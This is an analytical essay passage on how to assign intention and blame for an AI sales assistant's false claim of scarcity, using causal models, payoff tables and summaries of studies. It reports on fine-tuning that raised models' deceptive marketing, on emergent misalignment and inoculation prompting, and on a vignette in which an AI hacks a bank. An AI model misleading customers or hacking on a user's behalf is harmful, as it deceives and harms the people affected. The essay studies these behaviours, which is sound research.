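The remaining question is partly about what "policy" means. It can mean the complete rule that maps every possible conversation to a reply. That rule is fixed, so a new sentence from the customer is just another input. It can also mean the rule the assistant follows with this customer, given what it has read so far, which a new sentence can change. Under either definition, the investigator has to find out whether the reply changes when the lie stops being useful.

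### When the customer will buy anyway

Under the original payoffs, lying and telling the truth both yield 10 if the customer is certain to buy, so even an assistant that always chose the message with the higher payoff would have no reason to stop lying. We therefore assume that the developer's reward also subtracts 1 for a false statement.

| Message | Payoff if the customer is undecided | Payoff if the customer will buy anyway |
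|---|---|---|
| "This is the last one" | 9 | 9 |
| Forty left | 2 | 10 |

The assistant still intends the false belief under the payoff version of the test. It gets a reward of 9 for lying to the undecided customer and 2 for telling the truth, but it would get 10 for telling the truth if the purchase were guaranteed. The assistant therefore intends the purchase, and intends the false belief as a means to that purchase. This calculation assumes that the assistant acts as though it chose the message with the higher reward, which a trained model may not do.

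Suppose an assistant with frozen parameters has learned to say "this is the last one" whenever it has a sales prompt and a customer asks about stock. A customer writes that he has already decided to buy and only wants to know how many are left. The assistant still lies and scores 9, when the truth would have scored 10. Guaranteeing the purchase did not change its answer, so the assistant is lying by habit and shows no intent under the behavioural test. The customer is still misled, and a definition of deception that does not require intention, like the one in *AI Deception*, could cover this.

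Suppose the developer repeats the training with customers who buy no matter what the assistant tells them. Lying now gets a reward of 9 and telling the truth gets 10, so training that finds the policy with the higher reward produces an assistant that gives the true figure. Because the lie disappears when the purchase no longer depends on it, the intent belongs to the training process, although the frozen assistant has none.

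If the modeller treats training as background in this case, the intent disappears from the model, and the false message looks like a malfunction even though training selected it for its effect on customers. Training "intends" that effect only in the sense that it would have produced a different policy if the message had not affected customers that way. Whether the developer intended the result is a separate question, because rewards can favour lies that nobody at the developer noticed.

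Another assistant, also with frozen parameters, lies to undecided customers but gives the true figure once a customer writes that he will buy. By the behavioural test, this assistant intends the false belief at deployment. An investigator can establish this without retraining anything, so treating T as exogenous does not undermine this finding. The training process may also pass the test, since more than one system can intend the same outcome.

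A single test can't rule out that the second assistant has merely learned two habits, one for undecided customers and one for those who have decided. The tester could also make the lie pointless in ways that the training is unlikely to have covered, such as by telling the assistant that the customer's employer has already paid for the order, or that this shop's customers leave when they read that stock is low. If the assistant drops the lie each time, but keeps it when the added sentence is irrelevant, a list of habits becomes a poor explanation. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

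### The customers in the training data

Whether a frozen assistant adapts can depend on the customers in its training conversations. Suppose a share c of them said they would buy anyway. An assistant that always lies earns 9 per conversation, while one that lies only to undecided customers earns 9(1 − c) + 10c = 9 + c on average.

If c = 0, the two policies earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither in training. If c = 0.1, the adaptive policy earns 9.1, and the reward slightly favors it.

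Experiments with the video game CoinRun show the same thing with real agents. The player runs through a level to collect a coin, which in the standard version is always at the right-hand end. Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained. An agent trained on standard levels ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and carried on to the end. It therefore did not intend to get the coin, although the designers had made that the goal of the game. An agent trained with coins in many different places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

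In the shop example, a developer that trains only on undecided customers may get an assistant that lies by habit and has no intent, while one that trains on a wider range of customers gets an assistant that intends to mislead. Both assistants tell the same lie to the same undecided customer. An investigator who holds training fixed would report that the two assistants differ in intent but could not explain why.

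### Records of past customers

Training data can also carry information about how users react. Kenton and colleagues examine an earlier proposal for making content recommenders safer. The recommender would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. They point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If it is built from past users' clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions and, through them, the recommender's policy.

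The same could happen in the shop if the developer rewards the assistant for sales predicted by a program fitted to old sales records. If past customers bought faster after hearing that one item was left, the program gives "this is the last one" a high score. In a model of a single conversation, no arrow runs from the customer's belief to the assistant's payoff, because the payoff depends on the prediction, not on what this customer does. Ward and colleagues' result about causal paths then implies that the assistant can't intend the belief.

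If customers stopped reacting to false claims of scarcity, new records would lower the score for those claims, and the next round of training would teach the AI to stop making them. The system that collects records and trains on them therefore adapts to how customers respond. A modeller who treats the training data as exogenous removes the only path that represents this adaptation.

Splitting a training system into parts can also hide intent. In the common actor-critic design, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor gains by choosing actions with high predicted reward, and the critic gains by predicting accurately. If the modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears not to be trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect and recommend modelling either both components as agents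 or the pair as one agent. The incentive to influence the reward reappears when the pair is modelled as one agent.

### Training a model to sell

Researchers can intervene on training by fine-tuning a model and comparing it with the original. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and the prompt asked them to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers, who compared two pitches for each product and each chose one.

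El and Zou then fine-tuned each model in two ways. The first trained the model only on the pitches that most customers preferred and the reasoning it had written before them. The second also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They trained on 1,024 products, tested on another 1,024, and used GPT-4o to flag pitches that might count as deceptive marketing.

| Model and training method | Win rate over the original model, in points above 50% | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
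|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.26 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7% relative to the original model. The method that raised misrepresentation by 14.0%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand, raised the win rate by 5.93 points. Three runs of GPT-4o's check on the original Llama gave misrepresentation rates between 1.76% and 2.54%, so an increase of three per thousand could be noise.

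The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Misrepresentation rose in all four rows, and in all four comparisons that used a second set of simulated customers, described by characteristics such as age and income. The largest absolute increase with the second set was Llama's, from 2.44% to 3.58%. The sales gain also carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices.

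The prompt was the same before and after training, so an investigator who treated training as fixed would have nothing in the causal model to explain the rise in false claims. But both AI models already misrepresented products before the extra training, and that training may have removed some false claims while adding others, so the comparison doesn't identify which ones it caused.

The experiment provides less evidence about intent, because El and Zou did not include customers who would buy anyway. Qwen's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it made false claims to win sales. In the main experiment, its misrepresentation rate rose by 57% under the first method, while its win rate barely changed. A general drift towards enthusiastic language could produce the same pattern. A direct test looks feasible for small models, since each fine-tuning run took only one or two hours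 on a single processor. It would need customers who are certain to buy and a small penalty for false claims, as in the shop example.

A shop could do this kind of training itself. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, which rejected their election data but accepted the sales data. If a shop does the same, the modeller needs one variable for the developer's training and another for the shop's fine-tuning, to avoid attributing the shop's choice to the developer.

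### The same code with a different purpose

Training unrelated to sales can also change what a model tells people. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code became more likely to express harmful views on other subjects, including hostility to humans. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1 and also found it after fine-tuning on harmless answers expressing unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

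For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code presented in an educational context. Tan and colleagues write that this context reduced the broader misalignment. So two sets of examples can teach a model to write the same kind of code but produce different policies if they suggest different reasons for wanting the code.

A modeller who describes training only by the outputs it rewards would give both sets the same value of T. The equation from T to the policy would then be wrong for at least one set, just as D = S was wrong when it left out the training. Nor can a modeller safely treat fine-tuning as background just because it was about a different subject. But these experiments measured harmful answers in general, not false stock figures, so they are only indirect evidence about a shop's assistant.

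Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. This does not establish a cause, but it is a reason to treat the earlier training separately from the fine-tuning, especially if different companies carried them out.

### Prompts inside the training data

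Developers can also put system prompts into the training examples. Tan and colleagues do this to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait, and call the method inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the trait to every relevant training example, fine-tune the model, and then test it without the instruction. In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. After GPT-4.1 was trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English when tested without it, though often still in capitals.

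Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on a task's scoring, and from the unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. For insecure code, a more specific prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

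Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that requesting an unwanted behaviour during training made models learn less of it. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before fine-tuning worked better.

However, the trait does not always disappear. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misaligned answers with other system prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction also gave misaligned answers under some benign system prompts.

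In the shop example, the training prompt and the deployment prompt need separate variables, because the training prompt helps determine the policy M, while the deployment prompt S is an input to M. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on old sales chats full of false claims about scarcity, and it learns to lie under every prompt. If the developer had added "say whatever closes the sale" to each chat, the assistant might have learned to lie only under similar prompts.

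The addition would help customers in shops with a neutral prompt, but it would also increase the responsibility assigned to an operator that wrote "close the sale". In the OR version, that prompt is only part of a joint cause with the training, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Under the new policy, the same prompt is a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1.

A developer that tests this assistant only with a neutral prompt will see nothing but true stock figures. The developer can't tell from them whether the assistant always gives the true figure or lies only when told to close the sale. If the developer assumes the assistant is always truthful and treats its training as harmless background, they will blame the operator's prompt alone for a lie that also depended on the old sales chats in the training data.

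## Testing whether the operator or the developer intended the false belief

An operator whose prompt helped to cause a lie may have wanted the lie, accepted the risk of it, or never thought about it. We can tell these cases apart by applying the intention test to the operator and the developer, as we did to the assistant. The test has to use each party's own probabilities and payoffs, because an operator may expect the assistant to behave quite differently from how it does. The definition by Ward and colleagues allows only one decision variable, so we run the test once for each party. When the operator's prompt S is the decision, the message D follows an equation describing how the operator expects the assistant to behave.

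### An operator that gains from lies

Suppose the lie requires both the sales training and the sales prompt (the AND version), and the operator does not know how the developer trained the assistant. The operator thinks the probability that the developer rewarded sales (T = 1) is 0.1. If the developer did, the prompt "close the sale" (S = 1) will make the assistant lie about the stock, which is worth 10 to the operator. If not, the same prompt will produce an honest sales pitch (P = 1), in which the assistant gives the true stock figure and good reasons to buy. The honest pitch is worth 5. The neutral prompt (S = 0) produces neither the lie nor the pitch and is worth 2.

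Writing "close the sale" yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 on average. To run the test, we guarantee an outcome by giving it, in each context, the value it would have had under the sales prompt. Guaranteeing B therefore gives the customer the false belief only when T = 1, because otherwise the assistant would not have lied.

| Outcome we guarantee | What the neutral prompt then yields |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
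| False belief, B | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| Honest pitch, P | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 |
| Both | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 |

The neutral prompt does as well as the sales prompt only if we guarantee both the pitch and the false belief. The operator therefore intends to affect both, just as Louis intended to affect both deaths when he gained 50 from each.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible. For the operator that outcome is the lie, so it intends the lie and not the honest pitch, even if it expected an honest pitch nine times out of ten. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" often fits better than "intends" when an action has an uncertain result. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5,000,000, and a doctor hopes to cure a patient who has a 30% chance of complete remission. They also suggest counting all reasonably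 good outcomes as intended, which would include the honest pitch.

Ward and colleagues tie intention to contexts instead. Under their definition, the operator intentionally causes the pitch if T = 0 and the false belief if T = 1. Since the developer did reward sales, the operator intentionally caused this customer's false belief, however unlikely it thought that was. The definition follows Hal Ashton's list of requirements for definitions of intent in algorithms. One is that a party must be able to foresee a directly intended result, but need not think it likely. Otherwise anyone could attempt a crime that was unlikely to succeed and deny intent on the grounds that it would probably have failed.

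### When the false belief is a side effect

Now suppose each lie leads to complaints that cost the operator 12. A lie is then worth 10 − 12 = −2, and "close the sale" yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3, which still beats the neutral prompt's 2. If we guarantee the honest pitch, the neutral prompt yields 4.7, as before, which is now more than 4.3. The pitch alone therefore accounts for the operator's choice, so the minimal set is {P} and the false belief is a side effect. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing but not intending that the fire will destroy Alice's car.

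The two operators differ only in how much they gain from a lie. Let q be the probability of a lie and v its value to the operator. The sales prompt has an expected value of 5(1 − q) + qv, and the neutral prompt with the pitch guaranteed has an expected value of 5(1 − q) + 2q. For any q above 0, guaranteeing the pitch makes the neutral prompt at least as good as the sales prompt exactly when v ≤ 2. An operator that gains 10 from a lie therefore intends the false belief whether q is 0.001 or 0.1.

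This is hard to accept when q is tiny. At q = 0.001, the chance of a lie adds only 0.008 to an expected payoff of about 5, which seems too little to count as a reason. But the result assumes that both prompts cost the same to write. If the sales prompt costs k more, guaranteeing the pitch is enough when q(v − 2) ≤ k. An extra cost of 0.01 then makes the false belief a side effect at q = 0.001, but at q = 0.1 the extra cost would have to be at least 0.8. So when the sales prompt costs more, the operator intends the false belief only if the expected gain from lies would by itself have justified writing that prompt, which seems closer to what people mean by a reason.

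Investigators seldom know a company's payoffs, but they can learn something about them from what the company does after the first complaint. In the AND version, the operator can infer from one lie that the developer rewarded sales, so it should expect the sales prompt to produce a lie every time. If each lie lowers the operator's payoff by 2, the sales prompt is then worse for it than the neutral prompt. An operator that understands the complaint and keeps the sales prompt anyway probably gains from lies.

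### Means, by-products and rejected prompts

An operator might say that it wanted customers to hurry, not to be misled. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley case in which this kind of distinction depends on the choice of variables. The side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley spares the five people on the main track only because it hits the man on the side track and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, a person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death.

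For the shop, let H = 1 if the customer hurries, and set aside the honest pitch. If customers hurry because they think one item is left, the false belief is a means to the sale, and the operator intends it. If the assistant's pushy wording makes customers hurry whatever they believe about the stock, separate arrows run from D to H and from D to B. Guaranteeing that customers hurry is then enough, and the false belief is a by-product. The operator could support its account by showing that customers who have seen the true stock figure hurry just as much.

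We can also infer an operator's intention from the prompts it turned down. Suppose the operator considered a third prompt, "close the sale, but give the exact stock figure", which would always produce the honest pitch and so yield 5, but chose "close the sale" for an expected 5.5. Suppose also that a misled customer is worth 10 whatever the pitch. If we guarantee the false belief under the third prompt, that prompt yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, the same as "close the sale". The operator therefore intends to affect only the false belief, because it could have had the honest pitch without that belief.

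Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar choice, in which a man picks between two jobs that both pay $1,000. One will impress his girlfriend and the other will please his parents. If he takes the first and we compare it with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress her. A draft of the more careful prompt in the operator's files would therefore be strong evidence against the operator, because it would show that the operator had that prompt as an alternative. An operator that lost money on lies would have used the draft, since it would have earned 5 with it and only 4.3 without it.

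### Two developers

A developer usually chooses the training reward before it knows which shops will use the assistant. Suppose a developer expects half of its shops to write "close the sale" in the prompt. The developer takes a share of sales, so it earns 3 from a conversation with a misled customer and 1 from any other. Rewarding sales yields 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and rewarding accuracy yields 1. If we guarantee the false belief wherever the sales reward would have produced it, rewarding accuracy also yields 2. The developer therefore intends the false belief in every shop with a sales prompt, including shops it doesn't know about.

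A second developer has the same contract but never considered that its assistant might lie. It thinks that rewarding sales teaches the assistant to recommend more suitable products. Like the first developer, it expects 2 from rewarding sales and 1 from rewarding accuracy, but it attributes the whole difference to better recommendations. If we guarantee better recommendations, rewarding accuracy is just as good, so this developer intends the better recommendations. In its causal model, no customer forms a false belief under either reward.

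Ward and colleagues prove that a party intends only what its decision causes in its own causal model. The sales reward caused the customer's false belief, but the developer's model has no link from the reward to the belief, so the developer did not intend the belief.

A party can want an outcome and cause it without intending it, as an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not believe that hitting this pedestrian would kill his uncle, so he did not intend his uncle's death when he hit him. Similarly, the extra fees that the second developer collects from misled customers are weak evidence of intent unless the developer knew that the fees would come from misled customers.

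A modeller who leaves out the false belief B has shown nothing about whether the developer's own model included it. We have to infer the developer's expectations from evidence such as test reports and sales forecasts. If the forecasts assumed that customers would hurry to buy supposedly scarce items, the developer expected to profit from false beliefs. If its tests revealed false stock claims and it released the assistant anyway, it cannot say that it never considered them. We then need to ask, as we did with the operator, whether it stood to gain from them.

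Gain matters because Ward and colleagues define only what lawyers call direct intent, which covers results that a party wants for their own sake or as a means. Indirect intent also includes the "almost certain side-effects of directly intended outcomes". Ashton gives the example of a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft, and so indirectly intends murder. A developer paid a flat licence fee might know that its assistant will mislead customers in nearly every shop and gain nothing when it does. Under the intention test the false beliefs are a side effect, but a court that recognises indirect intent could still hold that the developer intended them. Probability does matter for indirect intent, and the operator that faces complaints thought a lie had a 0.1 probability, which is far from almost certain.

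### Why the belief condition does so little work

Sahbane and colleagues' behavioural test also requires that a deceiver not believe the false proposition. The developer chose its reward long before the customer asked about the stock, and would have chosen the same one whether the shop held one item or forty. It has no view about the stock, so it trivially meets this condition. An operator that writes "close the sale" without checking the warehouse meets it for the same reason. The remaining condition concerns only what the customer believes, so whether the developer or the operator counts as a deceiver depends entirely on intention.

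The intention condition requires the deceiver to intentionally cause the target's decision, which in the shop is the purchase. The developer that never considered lies did intend customers to buy, so on a literal reading it meets all three conditions and counts as a deceiver. An honest salesman whose customer has heard a false rumour about the stock might also count as one. The problem does not arise in Sahbane and colleagues' war game, where a weak signaller can prevent an attack only by making its opponent believe that it is strong. For operators and developers, it is safer to require an intention to cause the false belief itself.

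### Blameworthiness without intent

Many people would still blame a company that took a known risk of misleading customers. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that a company can be liable for an output it didn't specifically intend if its deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. Hilbert compares a language model to a die. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will come up, whereas the maker of a fair die chooses only the distribution of results but is still responsible for risks it knew or should have known about.

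Hilbert uses "intention" for any deliberate choice, such as choosing what to reward. In that sense both developers acted intentionally, although only one intended the false belief. Someone who complains that a developer "intended" what its assistant did can confuse these two senses.

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the operator that faces complaints has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 if both prompts are equally costly to write, because a false belief has probability 0.1 under the sales prompt and 0 under the neutral one. If the neutral prompt is more costly, we multiply the degree by

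(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. A larger N gives costs less weight. With an extra cost of 1 and N = 4, the degree falls to 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075. The adjustment is meant for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. An operator might want its lost sales to count as a cost too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mostly have in mind features of the action itself, such as difficulty or danger, but they leave the choice partly to the modeller.

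The operator that gains 10 from each lie also has a degree of 0.1, because the measure does not depend on what a party hoped for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as three separate parts of moral responsibility, and say it is unclear how to combine blameworthiness and intention. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, starts from the common view that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it caused the outcome (the causal condition) and was in some way aware of the possible moral consequences (the epistemic condition). The operator that faces complaints meets both conditions without intending the false belief. The developer that never considered lies meets the causal condition, but meets the epistemic condition only if that condition also covers agents that should have been aware but were not.

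### What a party ought to have known

Blame should often be measured using the probabilities a party ought to have had, rather than the ones it actually had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this in two hypothetical cases. In one, a driver who has had several beers thinks an accident is unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. In the other, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading a warning about patients with heart conditions, and the patient dies. Halpern makes the same distinction in law, where a person's actual beliefs are relevant to intent, but the beliefs they should have had may be more appropriate for liability.

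Suppose the assistant came with a document explaining that the developer had rewarded sales and that the assistant would invent shortages if told to close the sale. The operator never opened the document. If it had read it, it would have put the probability of a lie at about 1, so its degree of blameworthiness is about 1 instead of 0.1. The developer never considered lies, so its degree is 0 by its own probabilities. But if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, and half of its shops use sales prompts, its degree is 0.5.

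We cannot make the same substitution in the intention test, where we ask why the operator wrote "close the sale". An operator that faced complaints and had read the document would have expected −2 from the sales prompt and 2 from the neutral one, so it would have written the neutral prompt instead.

Because blame and intent are assessed with different probabilities, a party can also intend an outcome without being blameworthy for it. Suppose the operator gains from lies and thinks that the assistant will lie only if told to close the sale. In fact the training alone is enough to make it lie (the OR version), and the unread document explains this. Under the probabilities the operator should have had, the customer was certain to be misled under either prompt, so the operator's degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 1 = 0. The operator still intended the false belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept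 a similar result for a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They add that nobody can reasonably be certain such a backup would work, so in practice the degree of blameworthiness will usually be above 0.

### Three parties, one false belief

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) divides a group's total blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It considers every order in which the members could join the group and gives each member the average of what they add on joining. Suppose the developer and the operator together have blameworthiness 1, each is certain of what the other will do, and coordination has no cost. In the AND version, either party alone could have prevented the lie, so the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. In the OR version, only the second to join adds anything. Averaging over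 the two orders gives each party a share of 1/2 in both versions.

Adding the assistant as a third member reduces both companies' shares, so both benefit if the modeller counts it as a party. In the AND version, each of the three gets 1/3. In the OR version, the assistant could have prevented the lie by itself, but the companies could have done so only together, so the assistant gets 2/3 and each company gets 1/6.

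Intent does not divide in this way, because the result of testing the assistant does not affect the result of testing the operator, or vice versa. To test the assistant, we hold the training and the prompt at their actual values and compare the two messages it could send. To test the operator, we compare two prompts, based on what the operator expected the assistant to do. Similarly, a sales manager who tells a clerk to lie and a clerk who lies for the commission can both fully intend the customer's false belief.

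The table gives the verdicts in the AND version for the operator that gains from lies and the developer that expected to profit from them. T and S are each exogenous unless they are decisions, and D is a chance variable unless it is a decision.

| Decision variables | Assistant (D) | Operator (S) | Developer (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Cause, intended | Background | Background |
| D and S | Cause, intended | Cause, intended | Background |
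| D and T | Cause, intended | Background | Cause, intended |
| D, S and T | Cause, intended | Cause, intended | Cause, intended |
| S | Cause only | Cause, intended | Background |
| T | Cause only | Background | Cause, intended |
| S and T | Cause only | Cause, intended | Cause, intended |
| None | Cause only | Background | Background |

If the operator faces complaints, or the developer never considered lies, "intended" becomes "not intended" in that party's column and nothing else changes. The test applies only to decisions, so "background" or "cause only" does not mean that a party is innocent.

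In the OR version, suppose the operator knows that either the sales training or the sales prompt is enough for a lie, and still puts the probability of sales training at 0.1. The sales prompt now yields 10 and the neutral prompt 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, so the operator intends to affect what customers believe. But its prompt makes a difference only if the developer rewarded accuracy (T = 0). The assistant would have misled this customer under either prompt, so under Ward and colleagues' definition the operator did not intentionally cause the customer's false belief. If the developer had rewarded accuracy, the operator would have caused it intentionally.

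In the table, making the operator's prompt a decision variable never changes the verdict on the assistant. The verdict changes only when D becomes a chance variable, which is appropriate for an assistant that lies by habit, even when it has nothing to gain. A modeller may also legitimately give D a fixed equation just to test what the operator intended, but a report based on that test should not list the assistant as cleared.

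## How people and courts assign fault when a party is added or removed

In the table of formal verdicts, modeling one company's choice as a decision never changes the verdict on anyone else, but people's judgments are less stable. Two experiments from 2026 measured how people assign fault when parties are added or removed. One experiment used a bank theft and the other used four accidents, so neither tested judgments about an AI that lies.

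### An AI that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story about a bank theft that follows a conversation between a widely used AI system and a user called Henry Brown. The AI does the hacking in every experiment except the third. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party, which is a version of the but-for question.

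The second experiment varied who chose the crime. In the "low agency" story, Brown tells the AI to get money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. In the "medium agency" story, he asks it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the "high agency" story, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI chooses both the goal and the means. The first two stories differ in much the same way as the prompts "tell customers it is the last one" and "close the sale". The table gives the average ratings for causing the losses, including those from a later experiment that added the developer.

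| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 82.0 | 62.2 | not mentioned |
| Medium agency | 50.9 | 79.5 | not mentioned |
| High agency | 48.0 | 78.1 | not mentioned |
| Low agency, developer added | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Medium agency, developer added | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The AI is closer to the harm in every row, but Brown is rated higher when he chose the hacking himself, so closeness does not decide these ratings. In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. After a vague instruction, participants again gave the higher rating to whoever did the hacking (92.7 for Brown and 27.4 for the AI). After an explicit one, they also rated Brown higher (84.4 to 56.3), as they had when he gave the order. So when only one party intended the crime, that party got the higher rating, and when both did, the human got it whether he gave the instruction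 or carried it out.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an order, but did not measure perceived control. Wording may also account for some of the 31-point difference in Brown's rating, because the low-agency story calls him "a malicious user" and the medium-agency story does not.

In the low-agency story, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without Brown (24.0) and without the AI (21.8), but rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause. The AND version of the shop model would give two necessary contributions a degree of responsibility of 1 each. People evidently use "cause" to mean more than necessity, which is one reason Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by normality.

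### When the developer joins the story

In the fourth experiment, the low-agency story adds that the developer's own tests had shown the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and that the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency story, the developer skipped adequate testing, and experts said such testing could have revealed the failure in advance.

In both stories, the developer is far from the harm and does not intend it, but participants rated the developer about as causal as whichever party chose the hacking. They also blamed the developer that skipped the tests (82.2) about as much as the one that ignored the results (77.8), although they thought the one that ignored the results could foresee the harm better (80.8 versus 61.7). This favours measuring blame by what a party ought to have known rather than by what it expected.

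Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, Brown, but not those of the AI. In the medium-agency story, Brown's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1. But only the version without the developer included his plan to fund a political campaign. In the first experiment, which used the medium-agency story with neither the campaign nor the developer, Brown's rating was 42.2. The fall from that rating is about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in samples of 50 and 78. The developer version also has Brown leave the AI unsupervised while he goes shopping, which may have raised his rating and hidden a larger fall. In the low-agency story, his causal rating did not fall.

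The but-for answers moved much further. In the low-agency story, participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without Brown at 24.0 when the story left out the developer and at 58.8 when it included one. Making the developer's choice endogenous in a causal model cannot have this effect, so the added sentences probably changed the participants' equations. Someone who learns that the AI was known to be able to plan attacks on banks may assume that another user would soon have asked for one. The experiment therefore changed the facts along with the list of parties, so we can't attribute the whole shift to the list.

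### Describing the AI as two parts

The fifth experiment comes closer to changing only the description. It divides the AI into a language model, which plans the hacking, and a tool, which carries it out, while Brown does exactly what he did before. In the medium-agency story, participants rated the tool 78.4, the language model 68.7 and Brown 25.0 for causing the losses, compared with 42.2 for Brown in the first experiment. But they did not think Brown was less necessary, as they put the likelihood of the losses without him at 31.4, compared with 38.3 in the first experiment.

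A but-for cause remains one when a link is added to the causal chain, so the formal verdict on Brown would stay the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts they are shown. If so, an operator might look less responsible for a false stock figure just because its lawyers described the assistant as a language model, a stock lookup and a sales module. The effect did not appear in the low-agency story, where Brown's rating was 88.7, so describing the assistant this way may not help an operator that asked for the lie.

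### Taking the AI off the list

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a party instead of adding one. They asked 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors in two of four fictional cases, each with a $100,000 loss. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes another business's data from the server they share. The jurors first learned to count an action as fault only if it showed a lack of care, made a difference to the harm, and was the kind of action that foreseeably leads to such harm.

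Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. The researchers then explained that the AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the jurors redivided the fault among the other three. In the first round, about 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI received some fault in roughly 40% of verdicts on a leaked manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, but in under 10% on a diet plan that it had issued with a suitable warning.

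Three jurors who began with the same division of fault in the manuscript case illustrate what happened to the AI's share.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share of fault to the deployer, as the law often assigns an employee's fault to the employer. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. If the AI's share should likewise go to the deployer, part of it went to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). That part went to the user alone in 31 verdicts, to the victim alone in 23 and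 to both in 17.

The second juror scaled up the other three shares in proportion, and many of the 71 verdicts did roughly the same. The Shapley value, which we used earlier to divide blameworthiness, also scales up the developer's and the operator's shares in proportion when we remove the assistant from the shop example. Measured against proportional scaling, fault shifted from the deployer to the victim or the user in only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). So the size of the problem depends largely on whether an AI resembles an employee or an absent defendant, which we can't determine from the experiment.

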